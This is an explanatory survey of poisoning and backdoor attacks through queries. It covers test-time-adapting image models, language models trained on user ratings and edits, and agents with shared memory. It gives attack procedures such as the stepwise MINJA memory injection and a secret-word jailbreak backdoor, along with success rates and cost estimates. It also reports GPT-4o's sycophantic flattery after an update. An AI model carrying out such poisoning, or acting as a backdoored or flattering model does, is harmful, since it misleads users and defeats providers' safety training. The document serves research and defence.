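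On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, attacks using ten malicious pictures succeeded in 92.8% to 99.5% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10-C, which has smaller pictures, attacks using ten succeeded in only about a quarter of trials, and attacks using 40 succeeded in 83% to 93%. The attack can also cause errors on the other pictures in the batch. Against a method that only recalculates μ and σ, 20 malicious pictures raised the error rate on the other ImageNet-C pictures from 47.8% to 79.0%.

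This attacker has much more than query access. The attacker knows the model's current weights and can see every other picture in the batch, which Wu and colleagues suggest a malicious insider might be able to do. In the main tests, the attacker could also give the malicious pictures any pixel values. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 on the 255-point scale, the attack needed 32 malicious pictures to reach nearly 100% success on ImageNet-C.

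The attack reaches other users, but there is little reason to think it persists beyond the batch, let alone through a model update. It was designed to exploit only μ and σ, which the next batch replaces, and Wu and colleagues measured its success only within the shared batch.

### Damage that outlasts the attacker

The attacker in Cong and colleagues' study has less than ordinary query access, seeing neither the model's weights nor its outputs. But the attacker knows which adaptation method the model uses and has pictures similar to its training data. To attack TENT, the attacker trains a surrogate model and alters pictures to make it as uncertain as possible. If the altered pictures also make the target uncertain, they push its γ and β in harmful directions. The attack worked even though the surrogate had a different architecture and was trained on different pictures.

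Another method, DUA, keeps running averages of μ and σ, and random noise is enough to disrupt it. Ten noisy pictures lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network from 76.20% to 41.83%. The settings that Cong and colleagues used help to explain why so few were needed. In updating its averages, DUA gives the nth picture a weight of

0.1 × 0.94ⁿ + 0.005

so the first ten pictures together supply more than half of the stored averages. Once the model has seen a few hundred pictures, ten more supply only about 5%. An attacker therefore does best to strike soon after deployment.

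TENT was harder to damage. Forty batches containing only poisoned pictures, 8,000 in total, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on foggy pictures by 12.5 percentage points. When a fifth of the traffic was poisoned, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 11.6 points, depending on the type of picture.

Cong and colleagues measured these losses on 1,000 separate pictures, none of them poisoned. The damage therefore persisted without the attacker's inputs and would have affected every user. With TENT, the damage must have been in γ and β, because μ and σ were computed from the test pictures themselves.

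The damage faded when clean pictures followed. After 500 poisoned pictures and then 500 clean ones, the DUA model labelled 66.17% of blurred pictures correctly, which Cong and colleagues describe as its normal level. When the clean pictures came first, accuracy was only 44.43%. This fits the formula, because each new picture leaves 99.5% of the old average in place, so 500 leave about 8% (0.995⁵⁰⁰). Recovery may be slower in practice, because the clean pictures in this test had the same kind of blur as the pictures used to measure accuracy.

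Cong and colleagues call recovery from their attacks "inevitable", but warn that the loss of accuracy could cause an accident first. A provider could also end the damage at once by restoring the original weights.

### Results under stricter rules

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that both earlier studies exaggerate the danger. They assume the attacker can't see the current weights or other users' images, and must send poisoned inputs among ordinary traffic while the model is adapting. The attacker still knows the architecture and starting weights, which is realistic if the provider deploys a publicly available model.

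To fit these rules, Su and colleagues changed Wu and colleagues' attack so that the attacker designs the poison with half of its own pictures in place of the victims'. They changed Cong and colleagues' attack so that the poison arrives during adaptation instead of all beforehand, though Cong and colleagues had also tested poison mixed into the traffic. The revised version is stricter about timing, but it also lets the attacker design the poison on the target's original weights, which Cong and colleagues' attacker didn't have.

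Su and colleagues also designed two attacks. One makes the target model spread its probability over all the wrong labels, and the other makes it confident in one wrong label. In both, the attacker trains a surrogate to match the target's answers to the attacker's queries, so that the surrogate keeps up as the target changes. The poison must produce features inside the network that resemble those of ordinary pictures, which makes its effects more likely to carry over to other users' pictures.

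The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10-C, in percent, with the poison spread evenly through the traffic. Without adaptation, the error rate was 43.8%.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Wu and colleagues, revised | Cong and colleagues, revised | Su and colleagues, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7 | 26.0 | 33.8 | 73.9 |
| RPL | 21.0 | 21.9 | 22.4 | 72.4 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 23.4 | 45.2 |
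| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

The two older attacks did little harm to most methods. Su and colleagues conclude that adaptive models are more robust than researchers had believed. That seems right for CoTTA and ROID, but it seems doubtful for TENT and RPL, which the new attacks made far less accurate than a model that doesn't adapt. They also tested only general damage, so their study doesn't show how often Wu and colleagues' attack on a single chosen picture would succeed under the stricter rules.

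The new attacks affect all users, but these average error rates don't show how long the damage lasts after the poisoning stops, or whether it would survive further adaptation on clean images.

### A trigger created by queries

A backdoor needs a trigger, so general damage doesn't count as one. The attack in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) comes closer, because the attacker wants a trigger, such as a patch, to produce a chosen label.

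The attacker knows the model's starting weights but not its adaptation method, and prepares the attack on a local copy:

1. Divide the attacker's own pictures at random into three groups. Put the trigger on one group, which stands in for the victims' pictures. Add small changes to another group, and leave the rest clean.
2. Run all three groups through the copy as one batch.
3. Adjust the small changes so that the triggered pictures move towards the chosen label while predictions for the clean ones stay the same.
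4. Repeat with new random divisions, so that the changes work in many different batches.

The attacker then sends the altered pictures to the real service. The trigger enters the victims' pictures separately, for example as a patch on an object that a victim's camera records.

The two aims in step 3 conflict. Adding the two losses gave an average success rate of 37.65% for one trigger on CIFAR-10-C. Prioritizing the chosen label raised it to 91.03%. Across two triggers and five adaptation methods, success ranged from 79% to 96% on CIFAR-10-C, 67% to 93% on CIFAR-100-C and 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C. Without the attack, the same triggers produced the chosen label at most 3.64% of the time. The attack therefore passes the counterfactual test for a backdoor, using only test inputs.

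However, Nguyen and Nguyen's attack requires the attacker's and victims' pictures to be in the same batch. It affects other users, but the experiments don't show that the trigger still works after the attacker stops, let alone after the model adapts further. Cong and colleagues showed a persistent effect, but without a trigger. To test whether a trigger can persist, researchers could stop the attack, run batches from honest users and try the trigger after each one.

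The trigger may fade because ordinary pictures also use the normalisation layers, so each new batch can alter the attacker's changes to them. In the linear example, by contrast, clean data did not change the trigger's weight because only the trigger used it.

### Other models and real products

In some systems, many devices adapt copies of a shared model and send their weight changes to a server, which averages them. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls one of these devices and spreads damage through the average. This attacker has more than query access because they can submit weight changes.

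Researchers have also begun to study language models that update their weights during use, for instance in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026). *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) reports that attempts to get harmful answers from one open model succeeded more often after it had updated itself on harmful text from the conversation than when its weights were frozen. This result shows a general weakening of the model's safety training, not a backdoor.

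It is unclear how many products adapt this way. Cong and colleagues say test-time adaptation is used in autonomous driving and medical diagnosis, but for driving they cite the research paper that introduced DUA, not a product. All the attacks on image classifiers described here used laboratory models and standard test sets.

### Defences and their cost

One defence is to mix the batch's statistics with those from training:

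μ = τμ_train + (1 − τ)μ_batch

In the worked example, τ = 0.6 gives a mean of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8, so the model again classifies the benign picture with z = 6 correctly. The attacker can still cause an error by pushing the batch mean above 7.5. Wu and colleagues found that τ could rise to 0.6 on ImageNet-C before accuracy fell. They combined this with adversarial training, which teaches a model to label deliberately altered pictures correctly. Together, the two defences cut the success rate of 20 malicious pictures to about 20%. With adversarial training alone, 32 malicious pictures succeeded more than 70% of the time.

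Adversarial training also stopped Cong and colleagues' poison, but it lowered the model's ordinary accuracy and made each pass through the training data take about 13 times as long. Three faster defences failed: reducing the number of colour levels, resizing pictures at random and compressing them.

Su and colleagues tested safeguards that some adaptation methods already include. They started with a simple method like TENT, then ignored uncertain predictions, required altered copies of a picture to get the same label, and averaged the model's weights over time. Together, these safeguards cut the error rate under the team's stronger attack from 73.86% to about 20%, close to the rate without an attack.

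These safeguards may do less against an attacker who plans for them. Nguyen and Nguyen's malicious pictures produce more confident predictions than ordinary ones, so a filter that removes uncertain predictions lets them through. Their attack's success rate against CoTTA, which averages its weights over time, was about 13%, but it rose to about 41% when they also blurred, cropped or flipped the malicious pictures. Replacing the batch mean with a median, which a few extreme values can't move far, still left the attack with a success rate of about 80%.

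The surest defence is to prevent queries from making lasting changes to the model, though this reduces accuracy. Wu and colleagues note that methods which adapt to one picture at a time avoid these attacks but usually perform worse than those that use batches. Cong and colleagues say that one method, TTT, is much less accurate if it returns to its original weights for every picture. A provider could instead keep a separate adapted copy for each customer, so that attackers could change only their own.

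## Can users plant a backdoor in a model that is trained on their feedback?

A provider can freeze a model while it answers and still train the next version on user feedback. Anyone with an account can then influence the next version's weights through ratings, though more slowly than in models that adapt during inference. In experiments, an attacker's prompts and ratings have pushed small language models towards false claims and insecure code. The experiments that planted a separate trigger gave the attacker more access than the ability to prompt the model and rate its answers.

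### From a conversation to the weights

What a user does in a conversation reaches the weights in four steps:

1. Logging. The product records the prompt x, the response y and the user's reaction f, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. Selection. The provider decides which records to train on, and may filter out bad ones.
3. Preference tuning. The provider trains the next version on the selected records.
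4. Release. The provider tests the new version and, if the results are good, deploys it to everyone.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model, Composer, by reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model to earn more reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Software in the editor turns users' reactions into rewards, and each cycle uses billions of tokens from real use. The team tests each new version before releasing it, and the whole sequence takes about five hours. In one comparison, edits by the retrained model stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

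This pace is unusual. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, report that Cursor's code-completion system has an even shorter cycle, of 1.5 to 2 hours, but that most providers of large language models train on fixed datasets and release new models every few months. An attacker targeting one of these providers would have to wait months to find out whether the attack had worked.

Ratings from ordinary users have also changed a model used by the general public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. There was no attacker,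 and the ratings were only one of the suspected causes.

The main providers' terms allow the training on user feedback that this attack requires. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individual users' chats unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out rates a response, OpenAI may still use the whole conversation. It excludes chats from business customers and the API by default.

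Anthropic and Google have similar rules. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* makes training on chats depend on the user's permission. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) notes that this setting is now on unless the user turns it off. Google's notice for its Gemini apps, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such terms, says that turning off the activity setting keeps future chats out of training "unless you choose to send Google feedback". These terms show what the providers may do, but not how many ratings they select for training or how much weight they give each one.

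### How an attacker can use ratings

The attacker that Hillel and colleagues studied, who controls the prompts and ratings but not the responses, wants the model to give a false answer to some target question. This takes a prompt with three properties:

- It resembles the target question, so that what the model learns from one carries over to the other.
- The model sometimes responds with the false answer, so that the attacker has something to upvote.
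- The model doesn't always respond with it, so that training still has something to change.

Hillel and colleagues met the last two conditions by asking the model to choose at random between an ordinary answer and the false one. The attacker upvotes the false answer and downvotes the ordinary one. The attacker can better meet the first condition by adding the target question to the end of the prompt.

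The need for an uncertain response follows from the training method. The main experiments used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from single ratings. For a response y to a prompt x, its loss is

1 − σ(βf(r − z₀)), where r = log(P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x))

Here f is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. P_old is the probability of the response before this training, P_new is its current probability, and z₀ measures how far the model's responses have shifted overall. After an upvote, training lowers the loss by making the response more probable.

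Suppose that the model chooses between two responses and gives the false one with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a is a score computed from the weights. The push that an upvote gives to a is proportional to

d(log p)/da = 1 − p

Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p. If p is 0.99, an upvote does almost nothing. If p is 0.01, an upvote does a lot, but the attacker can give one only about once in a hundred attempts. An upvote's push is 1 − p and the attacker can give one with probability p, so the average push per attempt is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is a half, but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99 or 0.01, so the attacker does best with a prompt that gets the false answer about half the time.

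The factor 1 − p makes some prompts more useful than others. Hillel and colleagues put it slightly differently, saying that the attack picks prompts for which r starts near zero, but r starts at zero for every prompt if the new model begins as a copy of the old one.

Models mostly followed the instruction to choose at random. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of attempts, and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, in 46.67%. Zephyr-7B, another open model, included the false answer in 68% of its responses, sometimes along with other text. The researchers used GPT-5 only for this test and couldn't retrain it, so this result doesn't show whether the attack would change its weights.

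### What the training changed

The reported training results come from Zephyr-7B. The standard training set had 2,000 rated responses, of which a tenth were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for honest feedback.

In one experiment, the false claim was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. Before training, the model chose the false statement over a true one in 5% of two-option questions. After training, it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had added the target question to the prompts. Random guessing would give 50%, so the 51% result shows only that the model lost its preference for the truth. The 65% result is better evidence that it came to prefer the falsehood.

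With false financial news, such as a report of a sudden fall in the stock market, the share of false choices rose from 34% to 80.7%. It was still 73% when the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed in any of these experiments.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000, the model returned to its original answers about both the animal and the news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16% of the model's answers contained the poison. Hillel and colleagues expect more poison to close the gap, but the attacker in that run already supplied half the feedback, which no ordinary user could do.

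Training can make a model produce such a claim itself. When the researchers trained the model on plain questions paired with false answers, as someone with access to the training data could, it gave the false answer in 93% of open-ended responses. The attack through ratings may do worse because its prompts already contain the false sentence, so the model learns to pick the sentence when it sees it. That is enough for a multiple-choice question, but an open-ended question requires the model to produce the sentence from memory.

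Insecure code was the exception. The attacker rewarded programs that connect to a website without checking its security certificate, which lets someone on the network intercept the data. With only 200 poisoned examples, the model chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice questions and wrote it in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows is easier than teaching it something new. Programmers sometimes switch off the certificate check, so the model had probably seen such code in its original training.

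The effect also depended on the training method. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. On the task with the invented animal, Hillel and colleagues report rates of 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones under DPO. They call this comparable to the KTO results, but it is far below 51% or 65%. The DPO experiment suggests that the weakness isn't unique to one loss function, though the attack may not be equally strong under others.

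They measured all these effects straight after training, so it isn't known whether the changes would survive the next update.

### Is a false belief a backdoor?

A planted belief passes the counterfactual test, because the model expressed it much less often before the attack. It could also reach every user of the new version long after the attack ends, but it seems to lack a trigger.

Only questions about the wag bring out the false claim, but that doesn't make the topic a backdoor trigger, because any false belief stays hidden until someone raises its subject. If the topic counted as a trigger, any error that a vandal slipped into an encyclopedia, and that a model then learned, would be a backdoor.

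In a typical backdoor, the trigger is unrelated to the behaviour it causes. For example, a yellow sticker can make a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and the attacker can choose which stop signs to put it on. An attacker who plants a false claim about the stock market can't choose who sees it or when. It is therefore clearer to call the claim a planted falsehood, although it may do as much harm as a backdoor. It is also easier to find, since anyone who asks about the subject may see it.

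It is less clear whether the insecure code counts as a backdoor. The poisoned examples asked for programs that connect to one particular financial service. If the trained model skipped the certificate check only for that service, the service's address would be a trigger. If it skipped the check everywhere, the attack made its code less secure in general. The rates of 53% and 60% don't distinguish between these possibilities, but asking the same model for programs that connect to other sites could.

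### A real trigger planted through ratings

To create a separate trigger, an attacker could add an unusual word to some prompts and reward bad responses only when the word is there. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tests this with an attacker whom the developer employs to rate responses. The attacker writes harmful requests that end in a secret word, sees two responses to each and marks the more harmful one as better. The attacker wants the model to refuse harmful requests as usual but comply with any that contain the word.

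The developer in this study does preference tuning in two stages. The developer first trains a reward model, a separate network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The attacker's ratings affect this second stage only through the reward model.

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by altering a public dataset of human ratings from Anthropic. The reward model was easy to corrupt. Before the data was poisoned, a reward model with 7 billion weights preferred the safer response in about 73% of test pairs, with or without the secret word. When the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, that share fell to 42.5% for prompts with the word. When they poisoned 5%, it fell to 28.2%, so the model usually preferred the more harmful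 response. Its accuracy on prompts without the word didn't fall.

The final language model was harder to corrupt. In models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, the backdoor appeared only when the attacker poisoned about 5% of the ratings, or roughly 2,100 conversations. Poisoning 3% was enough if the second stage went through the prompts twice, or if the attacker targeted a single harmful topic, though in that case the backdoor worked poorly on other topics. The secret word had no effect on models trained without poison, so this is a backdoor by the counterfactual test.

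An ordinary user would find this attack harder. Rando and Tramèr think that 5% may be impractical even for a hired rater. Their attacker rates responses from a model without safety training, which readily writes harmful text. A deployed chatbot usually refuses, so p is small and a user would have few harmful responses to upvote. Rando and Tramèr also assume that nobody checks the ratings and that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages, which lets the secret word appear in the second.

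### When users can correct the answer

Some products collect more than ratings. If a programmer edits a suggestion from a coding assistant, the provider may train on the edited version. The user then writes the answer that the model learns, which removes the main obstacle for the attacker that Hillel and colleagues describe.

Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI* (short for feedback data injection), tested this on a code-completion system that they ran themselves. It used a model with only 350 million weights and trained it on five successive batches of code, which stood in for feedback arriving over time. The researchers planted three backdoors:

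- When a comment announces an encrypted connection, the model suggests an obsolete and insecure protocol.
- When a program loads a common plotting library, the model adds an advertisement for another one.
- When a program checks whether a certain library is present, the model suggests installing one with a slightly misspelled name, which an attacker could have published.

The attack needed very few poisoned examples. With nine among the 85,082 examples in the last batch, the three backdoors had success rates of 68.6%, 20.5% and 28.7%. With 0.1% poisoned examples, all three succeeded at least 94% of the time. None of the backdoors worked on a model trained without poisoned examples.

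Sun and colleagues then poisoned only the first batch, and trained the model on four clean ones. The table gives the success rates, in percent, straight after the poisoned batch and after the last clean one:

| Poison in the first batch | Insecure protocol | Advertisement | Misspelled library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 79.0, then 0.0 | 21.5, then 0.0 | 32.0, then 0.0 |
| 0.1% | 98.7, then 2.9 | 90.8, then 0.3 | 98.9, then 0.1 |
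| 1% | 99.9, then 95.8 | 100.0, then 31.0 | 99.7, then 91.8 |

A small attack therefore works for a while and then fades, unless the attacker keeps submitting poisoned data. Repeating the smallest dose in the fifth batch brought the success rates back to between 18.8% and 67.1%. The effect of the largest dose mostly lasted, although the continual-learning method may have helped preserve it, as in Guo and colleagues' study.

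An attacker can also use the provider's releases to learn about its filters. Sun and colleagues first planted harmless pairs of triggers and responses, each breaking a different possible filter rule, such as a limit on the length of corrections. After the update, they checked which pairs worked. In their test system, corrections of up to 100 characters got through, as did comments, but code with syntax errors didn't.

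Malicious feedback can do damage even if the model is never trained on it. Sun and colleagues rebuilt a system that saves users' corrections and shows GPT-3.5 similar ones as examples. The system accepted 88 of 94 malicious corrections. Depending on the attack and the search method, between 0.6% and 8.8% of later requests on similar tasks produced what the attacker wanted. The model's weights never changed, so deleting the stored corrections would end this attack.

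None of these three studies attacked a commercial model. Sun and colleagues avoided doing so for ethical reasons, and Hillel and colleagues point out that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate.

### What the attack would cost

Suppose the attacker needs N poisoned examples in the training set. If a share q of attempts produces the wanted response and the provider trains on a random share s of its logs, the expected number of attempts is

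N / (q × s)

In the experiment with false news, 100 poisoned examples had a large effect on multiple-choice answers. At GPT-5's rate of 43%, an attacker would need about 233 attempts (100/0.43) if the provider used every rating, or about 23,300 if it used 1% of its logs. One person with a script could plausibly run 50 accounts that each send 50 prompts a day, which would be enough to make 23,300 attempts in a little over nine days.

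That estimate is optimistic for the attacker. It combines the response rate of one model with the training results of a much smaller one, and it counts multiple-choice answers, which most users don't ask for. Getting the false claim into 16% of open-ended answers took 5,000 poisoned examples. At the same rates, an attacker would need about 11,600 attempts if the provider uses every rating, or 1.16 million if it uses 1%. The insecure-code experiment used only 200 examples, which would take about 465 attempts if every rating is used, or 46,500 if 1% are, provided the model writes insecure code as often as it gave the false answers.

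The formula also assumes that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training set. Hillel and colleagues found that the number mattered most, as other researchers have found for other kinds of poisoning. But the lowest share they tested was one example in a hundred, and a large provider could have enough honest feedback to make the share far lower.

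Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of poisoned examples matters more than their number, because training twice on data that was 3% poisoned was less effective than training once on data that was 5% poisoned. That comparison doesn't settle the question, since repeating old examples is not the same as adding new ones.

If an attack's success depends on the attacker's share of the feedback, the number of accounts needed grows with the number of people who give feedback. Sun and colleagues estimate that an attacker who needs 0.01% of the feedback would need about 10 accounts for every 100,000 users who share their data, if each account produces as much feedback as an honest one. By the same reasoning, the 5% in Rando and Tramèr's study would take about 5,300 accounts.

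### Filters, limits and tests

The prompts Hillel and colleagues used look unusual because they supply the answers and ask the model to choose. A provider could discard ratings on any prompt that dictates its response. This would probably stop the attack in its published form, but Hillel and colleagues didn't test this defense, and an attacker could try other wordings. In their experiments, using several wordings together worked at least as well as using one.

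Filtering out harmful content is less promising. Rando and Tramèr note that safety training needs harmful prompts, so their presence doesn't reveal an attack. Malicious approval may also be hard to tell from ordinary approval. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that, in two large collections of real chats, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised a chatbot for complying with requests that it should have refused.

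Sun and colleagues tried three existing detectors on their poisoned code, and none was useful. One caught 43.7% of the examples that carried the insecure-protocol backdoor but flagged 45.1% of the clean ones, so it did no better than chance. Another caught 2.5% and flagged 2.2% of the clean ones. The third, which looks for out-of-place words, caught 51.9% and flagged 46.0% of the clean ones.

A provider could instead reduce the attacker's control over each example. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rate the responses. For user feedback, this would mean having trusted raters re-rate a sample of the upvoted responses. They would probably reject a claim that an invented animal exists, but might miss a subtle flaw in a program. Neither study measured how well this works.

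Limiting how many examples each account can contribute would force an attacker to use more accounts. If the provider accepted at most five examples per account into a training set, 100 poisoned examples would require at least 20 accounts. Sun and colleagues propose giving less trust to suspicious users, but acknowledge that an attacker could buy or borrow genuine accounts. They leave the detection of malicious users to future work, so the benefit of such limits has been calculated but not tested.

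Tests before release can catch obvious damage. Jackson and colleagues, who watch for unintended effects of Composer's rewards, noticed that the overall rate of editing had fallen and found that the model had learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. A backdoor doesn't change averages like this one, and Hillel and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well on general knowledge as before.

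OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows how a change can pass testing before release even when it affects ordinary conversations. The update did well on the standard tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

The provider could run a more targeted test using the feedback itself. The stronger version of Hillel and colleagues' attack puts the target question in the rated prompts, so the provider could extract questions from those prompts, ask the old and new models each one, and inspect the answers that changed most. This might expose a planted falsehood or a preference for insecure code. It would be less reliable against a backdoor triggered by a secret word, because the extracted question would have to include that word.

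If the provider discovers an attack, it can go back to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o. But the poisoned ratings would still be in the logs, and some providers keep feedback for a long time (Anthropic keeps it for five years). Unless the provider removes the poisoned ratings before it trains again, the next version could acquire the same behaviour.

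## Can queries plant a backdoor in a system's memory?

In laboratory tests, queries can plant a backdoor in an AI agent's memory if the attacker and the victim share that memory. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a database or an email account. Many agents also keep records of past interactions in a long-term memory and retrieve them for use in later prompts. It is less clear how well an attack would work on a memory in daily use, because ordinary records can crowd out the poisoned ones.

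### How an agent remembers

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory into facts, such as a user's preferences; experience of past tasks and how they turned out; and procedures, which are instructions the agent can reuse. An agent may write a record because a user tells it to or because it has standing instructions to save whatever seems relevant. It may also do so when it summarises a long conversation or turns a finished task into a procedure.

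An agent that stores experience typically uses it as follows:

1. After answering a request q with the reasoning R, the agent saves the pair (q, R).
2. An embedding model turns q into a list of numbers, e(q). Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a new request x arrives, the agent compares e(x) with every stored e(q). The usual measure is cosine similarity, e(x)·e(q) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(q)‖), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.
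4. The agent takes the k most similar records and places them before the new request, so that the model receives (q₁, R₁), …, (q_k, R_k), x.

The model then imitates the examples through in-context learning, as in Zhao and colleagues' attack. Their attacker wrote the examples, but here the agent builds them from users' requests, so every user has some influence over them. The number of slots, k, is usually small, and was three, four or five in the agents that Dong and colleagues attacked.

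### Shared and separate memories

An attacker's record can enter a victim's prompt directly only if the attacker and victim share a memory. In that case, the record is part of v in the argument about stored state. Dong and colleagues mention hijacking the victim's account as an alternative, but that requires more than query access.

They say that many agent frameworks use a shared memory because an agent does better with examples from many kinds of task. They also say that ChatGPT's setting "Improve the model for everyone" lets users share their saved memories, but the setting is doubtful evidence of a shared memory. Its name suggests permission to train future models, and OpenAI's policy on user data gives users a choice about training. Training on someone's memories could influence a later model's weights, but it wouldn't place those memories in other users' prompts.

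Shared memory is more plausible within an organisation. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where doctors and nurses use the same agent and benefit from one another's past questions. An attacker would then need a staff account, which rules out most outsiders.

### How MINJA works

Dong and colleagues call their attack MINJA, short for memory injection attack. The attacker can't write the agent's reasoning, just as Hillel and colleagues' attacker couldn't write the model's responses, so the agent has to produce the poisoned record itself. Suppose that the attacker wants a medical agent to use patient B's data whenever somebody asks about patient A:

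1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false explanation, saying that A's data is now saved under patient B and that the agent should refer to B.
2. The agent's reasoning begins with "Data of A saved under B" and continues by looking up patient B. The agent stores the question together with this reasoning.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter explanation. The agent retrieves the record from step 2 as an example and reasons in the same way.
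4. The attacker keeps shortening the explanation until none of it is left.

The final record pairs an innocent question about patient A with reasoning that fetches patient B's data. The attacker removes the explanation because the agent retrieves records by similarity, and a doctor asking about patient A wouldn't include one.

Some agents store a record only if the user is satisfied with the result. This gives little protection, because the attacker is the user who judges the poisoned record.

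The researchers tested three agents. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital databases by writing code, RAP shops on a simulated website, and the third, which they built themselves, answers multiple-choice questions. In each setting they chose nine pairs of a victim term and a target term, such as two patients or two products. For each pair they sent 10 or 15 attack requests, mixed with 30 or 50 ordinary ones, and then tried 10 or 30 new requests containing the victim term. Injection success is the share of attack requests that produced the wanted reasoning, and attack success is the share of the later requests that did. Both are in percent:

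| Agent | Model | What the attack switched | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | GPT-4 | Patients | 95.6 | 57.0 |
| EHRAgent | GPT-4 | Medications | 98.5 | 90.0 |
| RAP | GPT-4 | Products | 96.3 | 77.4 |
| RAP | GPT-4o | Products | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Question answering | GPT-4 | Answers | 100.0 | 68.9 |
| Question answering | GPT-4o | Answers | 100.0 | 68.9 |

The averages are 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for the attack. Both models are now old, but Dong and colleagues report that the attack also works with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. All the memories started empty or nearly empty.

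### Why a poisoned record acts like a backdoor

The victim term works as a trigger. A request that names patient A tends to retrieve the poisoned records, which lead the agent to handle it incorrectly. Most other requests don't retrieve them. For the hospital and shopping agents, average performance on requests without the victim term changed by less than two percentage points. The question-answering agent's performance fell by ten points, perhaps because the poisoned records left it with too few useful examples.

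The attack also passes the counterfactual test, because an agent with a clean memory has no reason to look up patient B when someone asks about patient A. The effect lasts after the attacker leaves and reaches everyone who uses the shared memory.

The patient attack could still count as a planted falsehood, like those Hillel and colleagues planted through ratings, because the record amounts to a false statement about patient A. The attack on the question-answering agent is a clearer backdoor because the victim term has no apparent connection to the behavior it was meant to trigger. Whenever the term appeared in a question, the agent was supposed to move its answer four letters along the alphabet, so that A became E.

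Unlike a backdoor in the weights, a poisoned record has to compete for a slot each time. The chance that it affects a given request is

P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(followed | retrieved)

This splits the second factor in Xu and colleagues' formula, the chance that a planted instruction takes effect, into the chance that the system retrieves the record and the chance that it follows the instruction.

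### Six ordinary records

Sunil and colleagues repeated the attack on a hospital agent in January 2026. The agent had three slots and measured similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The researchers sent two attack requests, then asked a clean question about the victim. When the memory was otherwise empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six ordinary records, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

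The limit of three slots helps to explain the drop. When the memory is otherwise empty, both poisoned records enter the prompt. With six more records, eight compete for three slots, and edit distance puts the poisoned ones at a disadvantage. The test question has 68 characters, and one of the false explanations has 101. If a poisoned record consists of the question, a space and that explanation, it is 102 changes away from the question. Any stored question of 100 characters or fewer is closer, even one about another patient, because turning it into the test question takes at most 100 changes.

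Sunil and colleagues then sent four attack requests and varied the number of slots. The table gives attack success in percent, with injection success in brackets:

| Model | 3 slots | 5 slots | 10 slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 (26) | 20 (50) | 38 (100) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 (99) | 13.33 (93.94) | 27.27 (97.87) |

If GPT-4o-mini's memory held only six ordinary and four poisoned records, they all fit in the ten slots in the last column, so retrieval excluded none of them. The attack still succeeded less often than the original 62%. The correct examples therefore seem to help both by taking up slots and by giving the model something better to imitate.

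The results for Llama fit this explanation less well, because injection success barely changed. The protection must have come after injection, either because the agent didn't retrieve the poisoned records for the clean question or because the model followed the correct examples instead. The published rates don't separate these two causes.

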